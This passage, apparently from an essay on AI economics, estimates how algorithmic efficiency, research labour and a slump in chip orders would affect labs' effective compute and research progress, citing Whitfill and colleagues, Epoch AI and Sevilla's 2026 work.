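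Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms multiply the value of training compute about 3.5-fold a year. If that continued whatever happened to chip orders, a lab's effective compute (*A* times *C*) would grow sevenfold a year without a bust, and having 2.8 times less hardware would set the lab back by about six months instead of eighteen. The estimate of 3.5 is very uncertain, with a range from about 2 to 37, so the delay could be anywhere from three to nine months.

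In a middle case, Whitfill and colleagues add human research staff to the model, and halving the growth of compute then lowers the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. With the same figures, if compute grew 1.4-fold a year instead of doubling, research labour would have to grow about 3.3-fold a year, rather than 1.6-fold, to keep progress at its old pace. No lab could hire that quickly, but AI agents might supply the labour. The agents would need accelerators, which a lab short of computing power would have to take from its users or its experiments.

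Cheap computing power could also soften a bust. Epoch AI points out that the stock of computing power can grow for years even if spending stays flat, and that companies can do research with a fixed amount. Low rents would let universities and small companies run experiments they cannot afford in 2026. The machines would probably not stand idle for long, since Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

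But most of the machines that are cheap in a bust would have existed anyway, so they can help research only if someone else stops using them. Suppose half of all computing power would normally go to R&D. Without a bust, R&D would use 2 units at the end of 2028. After an order cut, it could still have 2 units if everyone else used only the remaining 0.7. At the end of 2030, R&D would use 8 units without a bust, which is more than the entire stock of 5.6 after a cut.
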